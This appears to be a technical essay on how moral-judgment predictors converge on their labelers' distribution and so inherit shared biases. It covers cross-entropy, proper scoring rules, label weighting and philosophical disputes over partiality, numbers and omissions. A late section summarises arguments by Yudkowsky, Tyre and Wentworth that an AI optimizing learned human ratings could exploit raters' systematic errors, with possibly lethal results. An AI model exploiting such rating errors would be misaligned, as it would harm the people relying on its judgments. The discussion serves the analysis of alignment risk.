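# Why a model trained to predict human moral verdicts reproduces its labelers' systematic biases

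## Moral verdicts, labelers and what counts as an error

A moral-judgment predictor is a machine-learning model that takes a written description of an act or choice and returns a moral assessment, such as "wrong" or "acceptable". Developers build one by collecting descriptions, asking people to judge each one, and training the model to match their answers. A well-known example is Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues released in 2021. It responds "It's wrong" to killing a bear and "It's okay" to killing a bear to save your child.

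Labelers make mistakes. Some are slips that nobody else would make on the same case, while others push most people's verdicts in the same direction. Anyone who builds or evaluates a predictor needs to know which mistakes the model will reproduce, and that requires first defining what makes a moral verdict mistaken.

### From a described case to a loss

Labelers are the people whose answers serve as training or test data, and a verdict is one such answer. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), a critique of Delphi and similar systems, represents the training data as pairs (sₙ, jₙ), where sₙ is the text describing a situation and jₙ is one person's written judgment of it.

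In an invented case, a manager reads an employee's private messages on a work laptop. Of ten labelers, six answer "wrong", three "acceptable" and one "it depends". If the whole pool of labelers would split in the same proportions, a labeler drawn at random would give these answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These probabilities are the labelers' distribution for the case, and the most frequent answer, "wrong", is the plurality verdict. The model also outputs one probability for each possible answer.

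Training needs a number that measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the verdicts. This number is the loss, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σₙ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

Here p(jₙ | sₙ) is the probability the model assigned to the labeler's verdict. In the laptop case, a model that assigns 0.6 to "wrong", 0.3 to "acceptable" and 0.1 to "it depends" has a loss of about 0.51 for each "wrong", 1.20 for each "acceptable" and 2.30 for the single "it depends" (using natural logarithms), for a total of 8.98 over the ten verdicts. A more confident model, with 0.98 on "wrong" and 0.01 on each of the others, has a loss of about 0.02 for each of the six majority verdicts and 4.61 for each of the other four, for a total of 18.54. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss over many thousands of such cases.

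Every term in the sum contains a description and a verdict that somebody gave. The sum has no term for the correct verdict, meaning the answer under whatever standard of error has been chosen and stated.

### Two gaps

A predictor can therefore fall short because its probabilities differ from the labelers' distribution or because the labelers' verdicts differ from the correct ones. Suppose the manager did nothing wrong by the standard someone has adopted, perhaps because the employee had agreed to the monitoring. A model that outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then matches its labelers exactly, but its top answer is still mistaken. Using more data or a larger model can bring a model's predictions closer to the labelers' distribution, but it does not make the labelers' verdicts more correct.

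Talat and colleagues argue that even a model that generalizes well can at best be expected to give the distribution of judgments that a poll of the population behind the data would have produced when the data was collected. Delphi's training labels came from crowd-workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Where the source datasets give demographic information, the workers overwhelmingly identify as white and American. Some of the labels are also not moral verdicts. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "It's bad", which is sensible health advice.

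Published scores often don't distinguish a model's disagreement with its labelers from the labelers' own errors. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 52 of them compare the model's judgments with a reference standard, which ranges from crowd-sourced annotations to expert opinion. Where the reference is a crowd, "accuracy" means label agreement, or how often the output matches verdicts that the developers held back from training. A score of 95 percent on such a test would show that the model is close to its labelers, but not how often the labelers are right.

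### Noise, shared bias and labeler-specific bias

Labelers depart from the correct verdict in different ways, and a severity scale makes the differences easy to write down. Let labeler i rate case x from 0 (harmless) to 10 (monstrous). The rating splits into four parts:

rᵢ(x) = c(x) + b(x) + dᵢ(x) + eᵢ(x)

The correct rating is c(x). The last part, eᵢ(x), is random noise, meaning error that is independent across labelers and occasions and has no consistent direction. For example, a labeler at the end of a long batch might miss the word "not" and rate a kept promise as a broken one, a mistake that she wouldn't make the next day and that the labeler beside her didn't make.

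Shared bias, b(x), depends on features of the case and points the same way in most labelers. For example, people in a seaside town may find it ruder when a tourist jumps the queue than when a neighbor does. If nearly all of them do, asking more of them will not remove the difference.

The remaining part, dᵢ(x), is labeler-specific bias, a consistent tendency of one labeler or subgroup that the others do not share. For example, someone who waited tables for ten years may rate every rudeness to staff two points higher than everyone else does. These tendencies average to zero over the pool by construction, because b(x) includes any nonzero average. Whether a bias counts as shared or labeler-specific therefore depends on who is in the pool. If the pool included only former waiters, the extra two points would be a shared bias.

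A single judgment can mix all of these. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon whose hospital woke him at 3 a.m. to choose which of his patients would get a kidney. He had a few minutes to decide and no time to read the charts. Any effect of his grogginess on the choice was probably noise. He presumably also liked some patients more than others, which is a bias of his own. If surgeons in general favor attractive patients, for example, he very likely shared that bias.

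The labels alone can reveal noise, if the same person is asked twice, and labeler-specific bias, if different people's ratings are compared. But they can't separate the correct rating c(x) from the shared bias b(x), because every rating includes the sum of the two. If the townspeople's ratings of queue-jumping tourists average 6, the data fit a correct rating of 6 with no bias exactly as well as a correct rating of 4 with a shared bias of 2. Separating them requires a standard from outside the ratings. The philosopher Thomas Kelly also defines bias relative to a standard. According to a review of his book *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he holds that a bias in the critical sense is a systematic, non-random departure from a genuine norm, so calling a verdict biased assumes a norm, even if it is unstated.

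### Standards for calling a verdict mistaken

The most demanding standard is a moral truth that holds regardless of what anyone thinks. By this standard, a verdict can be wrong even if everybody gives it, on every occasion, after long reflection. Defenders of the standard can point to practices that whole societies once endorsed. But it is hard to apply, because nobody has a list of moral truths to check labels against, and moral philosophers disagree about what would be on it. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that, outside extreme cases, ground truth is unattainable in moral evaluation. They add that pooling people's judgments does not supply it either, because different pooling methods give different results and the pooled judgments may well be inconsistent. When analyzing learning, one can still suppose that a particular verdict is correct by this standard and work out how often a model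 of these labelers would be wrong.

A less ambitious option is to judge verdicts by a standard that labelers already hold. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg observe that most people think moral judgments should not rest on ignorance, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion or prejudice, and that they criticize opponents on these grounds while exempting themselves. A verdict that came from one of these sources is therefore mistaken by the labeler's own standard. Justice Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in the 1970s when he held that most Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge it and would find it unacceptable if they were better informed.

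One way to apply this standard is to ask people which features of a case should not count, then check whether those features change their verdicts. In preliminary surveys that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report, the vast majority of participants said that race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. Another way is to give people more information and see whether they change their minds. If they do, and they regard the information as relevant, their earlier verdict depended on not having it.

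The standard doesn't settle what counts as an error when people disagree about which features are relevant, as the kidney participants did about criminal records and dependents. It also cannot identify a prejudice as an error if the person who holds it would still defend it when fully informed. In other cases, it may not determine whether a judgment is an error. For example, a person who gives a feature great weight among nine features and little among three may be confused, or may think with some reason that the context changes its importance. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the verdicts of informed, rational and impartial people as evidence of whether acts are right or wrong, not as what makes them so.

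Consistency is an even weaker standard. It requires only that an answer stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes, so it can expose an error without anybody knowing the right answer. The classic demonstration is an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Respondents read about a disease that would kill 600 people unless someone acted. One group chose between a plan that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. A second group read the same two plans described in terms of deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The certain plan drew 72 percent of the first group but only 22 percent of the second.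 If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the respondents would have answered differently under the other wording.

That inconsistency counts as a failure regardless of which theory of risk or rescue is right. But the test doesn't show which of the two answers to keep, and a labeler who consistently holds a terrible view will pass it. It also requires a prior judgment that the changed detail is irrelevant, which is easy to make when "will be saved" is replaced with "will not die" but harder when a stranger is replaced with the agent's own sister. In Snoswell and colleagues' survey, 28 papers assessed consistency in some form.

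### Disputed cases

In-group favoritism, scope insensitivity and omission bias are standard names for patterns in moral judgment. The names suggest that these patterns are mistakes, which needs checking because philosophers have defended something close to each one as sound.

In-group favoritism is judging the same act differently according to whether those involved belong to the judge's own group. Partiality, the special concern that people have for family and friends, is related but more respectable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, revised September 2026) notes that most of us live with considerable partiality of this kind, which is a problem for the idea that impartiality defines the moral outlook. The major traditions differ over how much partiality to allow. Cottingham's *Impartiality* (1998) reports that some utilitarians accept only the strictly impartial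 view, while others permit partiality as a means to greater welfare. Kantians ask for fairness and equal respect but tend to leave open how much partiality these permit. Aristotelians count the dispositions involved in friendship among the virtues that a good human life requires.

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, defends partiality. He imagines owning a supply of a life-saving drug. His friend David needs all of it to survive, while five strangers need only a fifth each. Taurek thinks he may give it all to David. He argues that if David owned the drug, David could keep it without wronging anyone. And if David may prefer his own survival, someone who cares about David may prefer it too, unless that person has a special obligation to the strangers.

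This argument is strong if one grants the step from what David may do to what his friend may do, but it does not justify in-group favoritism. Taurek would expect the strangers to understand his choice, just as he would understand theirs if the roles were reversed, so everyone has the same permission. He also doesn't think fondness cancels a real obligation. An army doctor who owes the drug to five soldiers cannot withhold it because he would rather save a foreign friend. A test designer needs to distinguish relationships between people in the case from the labeler's own relationship to those people. Whether a government may spend more on its own citizens than on foreigners is a disputed moral question, but a labeler who allows this only for their own government is showing favoritism. Most labelers would disown that favoritism if they saw the two verdicts side by side.

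**Numbers.** Scope insensitivity means that judgments barely change when the number of people affected changes greatly. Taurek defends this even more directly. When told that five deaths are worse than one, his character David replies, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose his own life, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as great. If Taurek had to choose between saving five strangers and saving one, he would flip a coin to give each person an equal chance, and he would do the same for fifty against one.

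In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) answered that Taurek's premises also imply that a bystander has no duty to save one stranger's life rather than another stranger's arm. Taurek had accepted this in his own paper, but many readers will take it as a reason to reject a premise. Parfit also appealed to equality, arguing that we save the larger number because each person counts for one, so more people count for more.

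Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that equality favors neither Parfit's view nor Taurek's. He compares Parfit's view to majority rule and Taurek's to unanimity rule, under which every voter has a veto. Both rules are anonymous, meaning that swapping two voters' preferences never changes the result, and treating voters as equals clearly requires anonymity. Majority rule is also responsive, meaning that one changed vote breaks a tie, but unanimity rule is not. Parfit's argument depends on responsiveness, which Taurek can reject without ranking anyone above anyone else. Muñoz ends by conjecturing that no theory-neutral argument settles whether the numbers count. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that Taurek's position leads to inconsistent choices. If that argument succeeds, his position is mistaken by the consistency standard alone.

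Even if Taurek is right, his argument justifies few ratings that stay the same as the number of victims grows. It applies to choices between separate groups of people. On Muñoz's reading, Taurek still forbids saving Bob alone when one could save Bob and Cait at no extra cost, so even on Taurek's view a labeler who is indifferent between those two rescues is mistaken. His view also doesn't excuse a labeler who says that numbers matter but rates a spill that poisons ten people the same as one that poisons ten thousand, because she is violating her own standard rather than deliberately following Taurek's.

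**Acts and omissions.** Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. Calling this a bias assumes that the judgment is an error, which is more disputable here than for the other two names because a long line of moral philosophers think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

The case against treating killing as worse than letting die usually starts from a pair of stories by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Smith seems no worse than Jones, and Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the replies. Frances Kamm doubts that the two men are morally equivalent, because she thinks one might permissibly kill Smith, but not Jones,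 if that would bring the child back. Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, objects to Rachels's inference. He argues that moral factors need not simply add up, so a factor can matter in general without making a difference in every matched pair.

Warren Quinn replies that the distinction between doing and allowing harm concerns justification. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, because a right against interference is stronger than a right to aid. Smith and Jones both lack any justification, so they can be equally blameworthy even if the distinction holds. This reply matters most to anyone who writes questions for labelers, because it implies that "How bad was this?" and "Was this permissible?" can have different correct answers about the same omission. Quinn argues that the right against interference is stronger because a person's body would not be his in any interesting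 sense if others could injure him whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose. Fiona Woollard has since developed this thought, arguing that people own their bodies and belongings only if they have both protection from harm and some freedom to withhold help.

Jonathan Bennett analyzed the difference between doing and allowing harm in terms of how many of the agent's possible movements would have led to the harm. Most people who accept his analysis conclude that this difference is too slight to matter morally. Critics reply that the analysis misclassifies cases. For example, it implies that a man who sets off a bomb by moving merely allows the explosion if almost any movement would have set it off.

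The 600-lives experiment is also relevant to this dispute, because some philosophers suspect that intuitions about doing and allowing are really intuitions about losses and missed gains, which a change of wording can flip. In Kamm's counterexample, a driver is taking five healthy people to get an antidote before a plague of snakes arrives. He may not run over a healthy person who blocks the road, although everyone concerned faces a loss. That seems right, and it shows that the distinction does not reduce to wording, though not that labelers apply it well. Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that people's moral appraisal of a behavior affects whether they classify it as doing or allowing, so some labelers may assign blame first and classify the behavior to match. A higher rating for harmful acts is therefore not by itself evidence of error, but it becomes evidence if the labeler drops the difference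 on seeing both cases together, or if rewording the same conduct reverses it.

### If there is no moral truth

A skeptic may object that if no moral facts exist, labelers cannot get them wrong, so a model that matches its labelers has no errors to reproduce.

The function that minimizes the loss is the same whether c(x) stands for a moral fact, a philosopher's opinion or nothing at all, because the loss contains only verdicts and probabilities. If most labelers rate queue-jumping by tourists two points higher than queue-jumping by neighbors, a good enough predictor will do so too. The model reproduces this difference whether we call it a bias or, as the skeptic may prefer, a tendency.

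The skeptic also accepts two of the standards. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that many moral anti-realists, who deny that there are moral facts independent of people's attitudes, agree that moral judgments should not rest on ignorance or bias. If a surgeon believes that personal liking should not decide who gets a kidney but lets it decide anyway, he has made an error by his own principles. The consistency standard doesn't depend on moral facts either. If respondents reverse their choice when "saved" becomes "die", their inconsistency is a problem on any metaethical view.

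The skeptic can't call a verdict mistaken when people hold it consistently, on full information and with a clear head. Snoswell and colleagues would still allow some criticism of such verdicts, by asking whether they fall within the range that reasonable people could accept, though only 10 of the 69 papers they surveyed measured anything like that. A charge of bias is therefore only as clear as the standard behind it. A realist and a skeptic can both check whether verdicts change when the victim's nationality changes. But calling verdicts too lenient on omissions takes Bennett's side against Quinn, and anyone who makes that claim should say so.

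## What the training loss converges on

In the laptop case, the model that matched the labelers' proportions had a lower loss than the more confident one, and no other probabilities would have reduced it further. A few lines of algebra show why and also show what a model approaches as training lowers its loss.

### Cross-entropy and the labelers' distribution

Write qⱼ for the probability that a labeler drawn at random gives verdict j on a certain case, and pⱼ for the probability that the model assigns to that verdict. When the labeler gives verdict j, the loss is −log pⱼ. The expected loss is therefore −Σⱼ qⱼ log pⱼ. Adding and subtracting the sum of qⱼ log qⱼ splits it in two:

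−Σⱼ qⱼ log pⱼ = −Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ + Σⱼ qⱼ log(qⱼ / pⱼ)

The term −Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ is the entropy of the labelers' distribution. It is zero if all labelers agree and grows as they split more evenly. The model's probabilities do not appear in it, so training can reduce only the remaining term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the prediction from the labelers' distribution.

The divergence is never negative. For any positive number t, log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = pⱼ / qⱼ, multiplying by qⱼ and summing over the verdicts that labelers actually give yields

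Σⱼ qⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ) ≤ Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ≤ 0

The last step holds because the qⱼ add up to 1 and the pⱼ add up to at most 1. The left-hand side is the negative of the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only if every ratio pⱼ / qⱼ is 1, meaning the prediction and the labelers' distribution are the same.

In the laptop case, the more confident model's loss averaged 1.854 nats per verdict (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). Of this, 0.898 was entropy, which was also part of the better model's loss, and 0.956 was divergence.

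A real training set contains many cases, and the expected loss over all of them is an average of such sums, weighted by how often each case comes up. The weights don't change where each sum has its minimum, so a model that can set its prediction for each case separately minimizes the average by minimizing every sum. The loss minimizer, the prediction function with the lowest expected training loss, therefore gives the labelers' distribution for every case. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) state the general theorem for every loss whose unique minimum is at the true distribution.

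### Squared error and the labelers' mean

For ratings on a severity scale, developers often train the model to return a single number and use the squared error as the loss. Let the labelers' ratings r of a case have mean μ and variance σ², and let the model predict a. The error r − a is the sum of r − μ and μ − a. Squaring it and averaging over labelers gives

E(r − a)² = E(r − μ)² + 2(μ − a)·E(r − μ) + (μ − a)²

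Ratings differ from their own mean by zero on average, so the middle term vanishes:

E(r − a)² = σ² + (μ − a)²

With squared-error loss, the expected loss is the variance of the labelers' verdicts plus the squared distance between the model's prediction and their mean. The model cannot reduce the variance, which comes from disagreement among the labelers, so the best prediction is the mean.

If ratings of queue-jumping tourists in the seaside town average 6 with a variance of 3, a prediction of 6 has an expected squared error of 3, while a prediction of 4 has an expected squared error of 7. This is true even if 4 is the correct rating and the townspeople share a bias of two points. Removing the bias from the prediction raises the loss by the square of the bias.

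The formula also covers yes-or-no verdicts. If 1 stands for "wrong" and 0 for "acceptable", the mean is the share q of labelers who say "wrong", and the variance is q(1 − q). A model that assigns probability p to "wrong" has an expected squared error of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest at p = q. Squared error and cross-entropy therefore have the same minimizer here.

### A case where most labelers are right

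Suppose that 70 percent of labelers call an act "wrong", 30 percent call it "acceptable", and "wrong" is the correct verdict. One might expect a model to do better by this measure as it grows more confident in the correct answer, but its loss goes up:

| Probability on "wrong" | Expected cross-entropy (nats) | Expected squared error | Cross-entropy if every label were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.357 |
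| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.294 | 0.010 |

Greater confidence raises both losses on the labels that people actually gave. It would lower the loss if every label were correct, as the last column shows.

Models trained to predict moral verdicts usually compute a score, the log-odds of "wrong", and convert it to a probability, p. Under cross-entropy loss, each "wrong" label pushes the score up in proportion to 1 − p, and each "acceptable" label pushes it down in proportion to p. Suppose the model predicts p = 0.90 for a case and is trained on 100 labels for it, 70 "wrong" and 30 "acceptable". The upward push is 70 × 0.1 = 7 and the downward push is 30 × 0.9 = 27, so the score falls. At p = 0.70, both pushes are 21, and the score does not change on average.

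Cross-entropy penalizes near-certainty much more than squared error does. If 70% of labelers give a particular verdict, raising its predicted probability from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.624 nats to the expected cross-entropy but only 0.044 to the expected squared error. This is because −log p has no upper limit as the probability p assigned to the labeler's verdict approaches zero, whereas the squared error on a yes-or-no verdict never exceeds 1.

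Whether this matters depends on how people use the output. A developer who takes only the top answer gets "wrong" from all three models in the table, which is correct. But 0.70 is the share of labelers who would call the act wrong, not the probability that it is wrong, and someone could easily confuse the two. If the developer samples answers from the model's probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, the model at 0.70 will answer "acceptable" about three times in ten.

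*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines when a model trained on the output of several experts can outperform all of them. The distribution that minimizes cross-entropy is the average of the experts' distributions. The paper proves that the expected score of answers sampled from it is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. It also shows that concentrating the sampling on the most probable answers can remove this limit, provided that always giving the top answer beats the best expert.

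Now suppose the same 70 percent say "wrong" but the correct verdict is "acceptable". The expected losses for 0.70, 0.90 and 0.99 are the same as before. A model that puts 0.90 on "acceptable" is much closer to the truth, but its expected cross-entropy is 1.643 nats and its expected squared error is 0.570, both far above the minimum. The loss minimizer still puts 0.70 on "wrong", and this time its top answer is incorrect too.

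### Would a different loss help?

Both losses come from research on rewarding honest forecasts, which also shows how much freedom a developer has in choosing another loss. Scoring systems at the US Weather Bureau, where the meteorologist Glenn Brier worked, gave forecasters an incentive to forecast something other than what they expected. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed grading forecasters by the squared differences between their stated probabilities and what happened.

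In his example, it rains on three days out of ten, the same 70/30 split as in the moral case, and the forecaster cannot tell one day from another. The result is also the same. The best constant forecast is a 0.3 probability of rain, which scores 0.42 (lower is better). A forecast of 0.2 scores 0.44, and a forecaster who always predicts "no rain" with certainty, because it is more common, scores 0.60. These scores are twice what the formula above gives because Brier adds up the errors for both "rain" and "no rain".

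A scoring rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their true belief, and strictly proper if any other report lowers that expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea at least as far back as I. J. Good, who proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. This score is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. John McCarthy stated the property clearly in 1956. In training, the labelers' distribution of verdicts takes the place of the forecaster's belief, so a strictly proper loss is lowest when the model reports that distribution.

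There are infinitely many strictly proper losses, and the statistician Leonard Savage described them in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of his result. For yes-or-no verdicts, the result can be drawn on a graph with the share q of labelers who say "wrong" on the horizontal axis and the expected loss on the vertical axis. For any fixed prediction p, the expected loss is q times the loss on a "wrong" label plus (1 − q) times the loss on an "acceptable" label, so it plots as a straight line. Under a strictly proper loss, the lowest expected loss at each q forms an arch, and the line for p touches the arch at q = p and lies above it everywhere else.

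The height of the arch is the entropy, and the gap between the line and the arch is the divergence. For squared error, the arch is q(1 − q) and the gap is (p − q)², as in the formula above. Savage's result is that, apart from technical conditions, a loss is strictly proper if and only if it comes from an arch of this kind. Switching from one strictly proper loss to another changes how steeply the loss rises away from the minimum, but the minimum stays at the labelers' distribution. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their curves are upside down compared with the arch here.

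A developer could choose an improper loss instead. The simplest is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the labeler's verdict. In the 70/30 case, a prediction of 0.70 on "wrong" then has an expected loss of 0.42, a prediction of 0.99 has 0.304, and complete certainty has the lowest, 0.30. Minimizing this loss makes the model certain of the plurality verdict, so it would be certain of "wrong" even if "acceptable" were correct. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a version of this rule for continuous outcomes and warn against it despite its intuitive appeal.

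The limitation applies to every loss that depends only on the prediction and a labeler's verdict. If ℓ(p, j) is the loss when the model predicts p and the labeler gives verdict j, the expected loss is Σⱼ qⱼ ℓ(p, j), where qⱼ is the probability that a labeler gives verdict j. Apart from the prediction, this sum depends only on the distribution of labelers' verdicts. A different loss can lead the model to a different summary of that distribution, but the summary does not depend on which verdict is correct.

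### Medians, pluralities and comparisons

The total absolute error, |r − a| summed over all ratings r, is smallest when the prediction a is the median rating. Raising a slightly increases the error for every rating below it and reduces the error for every rating above it, so the total stops falling when equally many ratings lie on each side. If five labelers rate an insult 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, a model trained with absolute error will approach 3, while one trained with squared error will approach 4.2. The choice of loss therefore affects how much influence a few extreme labelers have. A bias that nearly all labelers share shifts both the median and the mean.

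Zero-one loss is 1 if the model's answer differs from the labeler's and 0 if it matches. Answering j has an expected loss of 1 − qⱼ, so the best answer is the plurality verdict. Gneiting and Raftery classify this rule as proper but not strictly proper, since all predictions with the same top answer get the same score. In the 70/30 case, models that put 0.70, 0.90 and 0.99 on "wrong" would all have an expected loss of 0.30. Label agreement is 1 minus the average zero-one loss, so a benchmark that reports only label agreement can't distinguish these three models.

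Some developers ask labelers to compare two acts and say which is worse. The model gives each act a score s, and the probability that a labeler will call act A worse than act B is modeled as 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))). Training minimizes the logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy between this probability and the labelers' choices. By the derivation above, the loss is lowest when the probability equals the share q of labelers who choose A. Solving for the scores gives

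s_A − s_B = log(q / (1 − q))

The difference between the scores is thus the log-odds of the labelers' preference. If 70 percent call A worse, the difference is 0.85. A large difference means that labelers agree about which act is worse, even if it is only slightly worse. For example, nearly everyone might agree that stealing two dollars is worse than stealing one.

Scores that fit every comparison may not exist. If 70 percent of labelers call A worse than B and 70 percent call B worse than C, scores that fit both results imply that about 84 percent will call A worse than C. If the actual share is only 70 percent, the model can't match all three comparisons, and minimizing the loss produces a compromise between them.

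### Who supplies the labels

"A labeler drawn at random" needs some care, because developers usually draw labels rather than people. Let fᵢ(j | x) be the probability that labeler i gives verdict j on case x, and let wᵢ(x) be the share of the labels on such cases that come from labeler i. The distribution that the model converges on is

q(j | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) fᵢ(j | x)

Zhang and colleagues assume that an expert chosen uniformly at random labels each input, which makes all the weights equal. This rarely holds for crowd-sourced data, because some people label far more than others. Suppose that ten of a hundred labelers produce 60 percent of the labels. If these ten call a certain act "wrong" 90 percent of the time and the other ninety do so 50 percent of the time, the probability of "wrong" is 0.54 averaged over labelers but 0.74 averaged over labels, and the model will approach the second figure.

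The weights may also vary from case to case. The former waiters, for example, rate rudeness to staff two points higher than other labelers do. If they make up a tenth of the labelers and label restaurant cases as often as everyone else, they raise the mean rating on those cases by 0.2. But if labelers choose their own tasks and the former waiters supply half of the labels on restaurant cases, they raise it by a full point. The subgroup's tendency then becomes a substantial part of what the model learns about these cases, although a survey that counted each labeler once would barely show it.

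Assigning cases at random keeps each labeler's influence from varying with the case. To give every labeler the same influence, a developer must also limit how many labels each person supplies or weight each label by the inverse of its labeler's total. Either step changes whose verdicts the model converges on. If the ten busiest labelers and the other ninety share a bias, that bias will remain under any weighting.

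Combining verdicts before training also changes the target. Suppose five labelers judge each case and the developer keeps only the majority verdict. If each labeler has a 70 percent chance of saying "wrong", the majority will say it about 84 percent of the time. A model trained on the majority verdicts will approach a predicted probability of 0.84 for "wrong" rather than 0.70, even though the labelers and their opinions are the same.

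### Conditions for convergence

These results describe a minimum, which an actual model reaches only under certain conditions.

The derivations use expected losses, as if the developer had unlimited labels. If a pool of labels splits 70/30, the share in a sample of ten will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and the share in a sample of a thousand by about 1.4. Many datasets have only one verdict per description, and the training loss on such a description is lowest when the model puts all the probability on that verdict. A model flexible enough to do this everywhere would memorize its labels instead of learning the labelers' distribution. To learn the distribution, it must treat similar cases alike, so that verdicts on one case inform its predictions on another. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper losses behave differently on finite samples, even though they share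 a minimizer in the limit.

The model must be able to represent the labelers' distribution. A model that cannot distinguish two cases must give both the same prediction, and it minimizes the loss by averaging their distributions. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the learner choose any function. When a model cannot match every distribution, the choice of loss matters more. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper losses can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinite data.

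Training must find the minimum of the loss. In practice, developers stop after a limited number of steps and often add penalties that discourage extreme predictions. They usually then train chatbots in other ways, which Zhang and colleagues leave out of their analysis. A later stage with a different objective can move the model away from that minimum.

Waghmare and Ziegel's theorem determines the model's prediction only for cases that the training distribution can produce. Two functions that agree on all of those cases have the same expected loss, however much they differ elsewhere. For instance, a model trained only on quarrels between neighbors could match its labelers perfectly on those and give almost any answer about battlefield triage. For the result to carry over to a test, the people who supply the test verdicts must also resemble those who labeled the training data.

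If any of these conditions fails, the model may turn out more biased than its labelers or less biased.

### Predicting errors and optimizing for them

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. In item 20, on training with human feedback, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that the best predictive explanation of their answers therefore predicts these errors too. He calls this a fact about the environment, not about the system being trained.

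The derivations above show that if labelers err consistently on some kind of case, a model that gives the correct verdict diverges from their distribution and so has a higher expected loss than a model that reproduces the error. This is true of any learning algorithm that minimizes the loss. The algebra leaves out how easily a model can learn a given error, which Yudkowsky's phrase "compactly describable" addresses. "Add two points if the person jumping the queue is a tourist" is a short rule, so a model can learn it from a moderate number of examples. No comparable rule predicts when a tired labeler will overlook the word "not".

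Item 20 also contains the much stronger claim that perfectly learning and then maximizing the rewards human operators assign would kill those operators. The convergence results do not establish this, because they apply to a model that predicts verdicts, not to a system that chooses actions to get high ratings. A developer combines the two by using a predictor of human ratings as the reward for training another system.

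In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, Tyre imagines people scoring a fixed set of descriptions, as a moral predictor's labelers do, and a developer training a reward model on the scores. He grants that the model would inherit systematic biases and that some value would be lost where it is wrong, but he doesn't see why a model that is "a little off, in a predictable direction" would be catastrophic. Wentworth answers that "bias" is technically correct but misleading, because it suggests that the data are approximately right. He thinks human ratings are very far from what people want in many kinds of situation, though he accepts that an approximation would be good enough if it were approximately correct everywhere.

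Wentworth's condition matters because an average can hide a large local error. Suppose labelers have no shared bias on 98 percent of cases and a shared bias of five points on the other 2 percent. The average bias is then only a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale. A predictor asked about everyday cases would seldom show the five-point bias. But a system searching for highly rated actions might find the 2 percent quickly if the bias there makes bad actions look good.

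Tyre replies that a very large and varied set of examples might narrow down a concept such as happiness enough that any remaining ambiguity does no harm. This is plausible when the examples are right and the only difficulty is that several concepts fit them. More examples from the same people wouldn't correct a shared bias, because they would contain the same error.

The size of the gap for moral verdicts is an empirical question that the dialogue does not settle. Wentworth's everyday examples are about happiness. One is that waiting in line took up 95 percent of his time at a theme park but only about 30 percent of his memory of it. Such examples make it believable that ratings can be badly wrong without anyone noticing, but misjudging someone else's actions is a different kind of error from misremembering one's own experience.

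## Which errors cancel across labelers and which remain

A developer who doubts individual verdicts can collect several for each case and combine them. This almost eliminates some of the labelers' errors but does not reduce others.

### The squared error of an average

Labeler i's rating of case x is the sum of the correct rating c(x), the shared bias b(x), the labeler-specific bias dᵢ(x) and the noise eᵢ(x). Every rating of the case contains the same c(x) and the same b(x), so the average of n ratings contains them too. The error of the average is

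r̄(x) − c(x) = b(x) + (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ(x) + (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ(x)

If the developer draws labelers at random from a large pool, the terms dᵢ and eᵢ have a mean of zero and are uncorrelated. Squaring the error produces cross-products, such as b(x) times dᵢ(x), which therefore average to zero, and only the squares remain. A sum of n uncorrelated terms with variance σ_d² has variance nσ_d², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². Hence

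E(r̄ − c)² = b² + σ_d²/n + σ_e²/n

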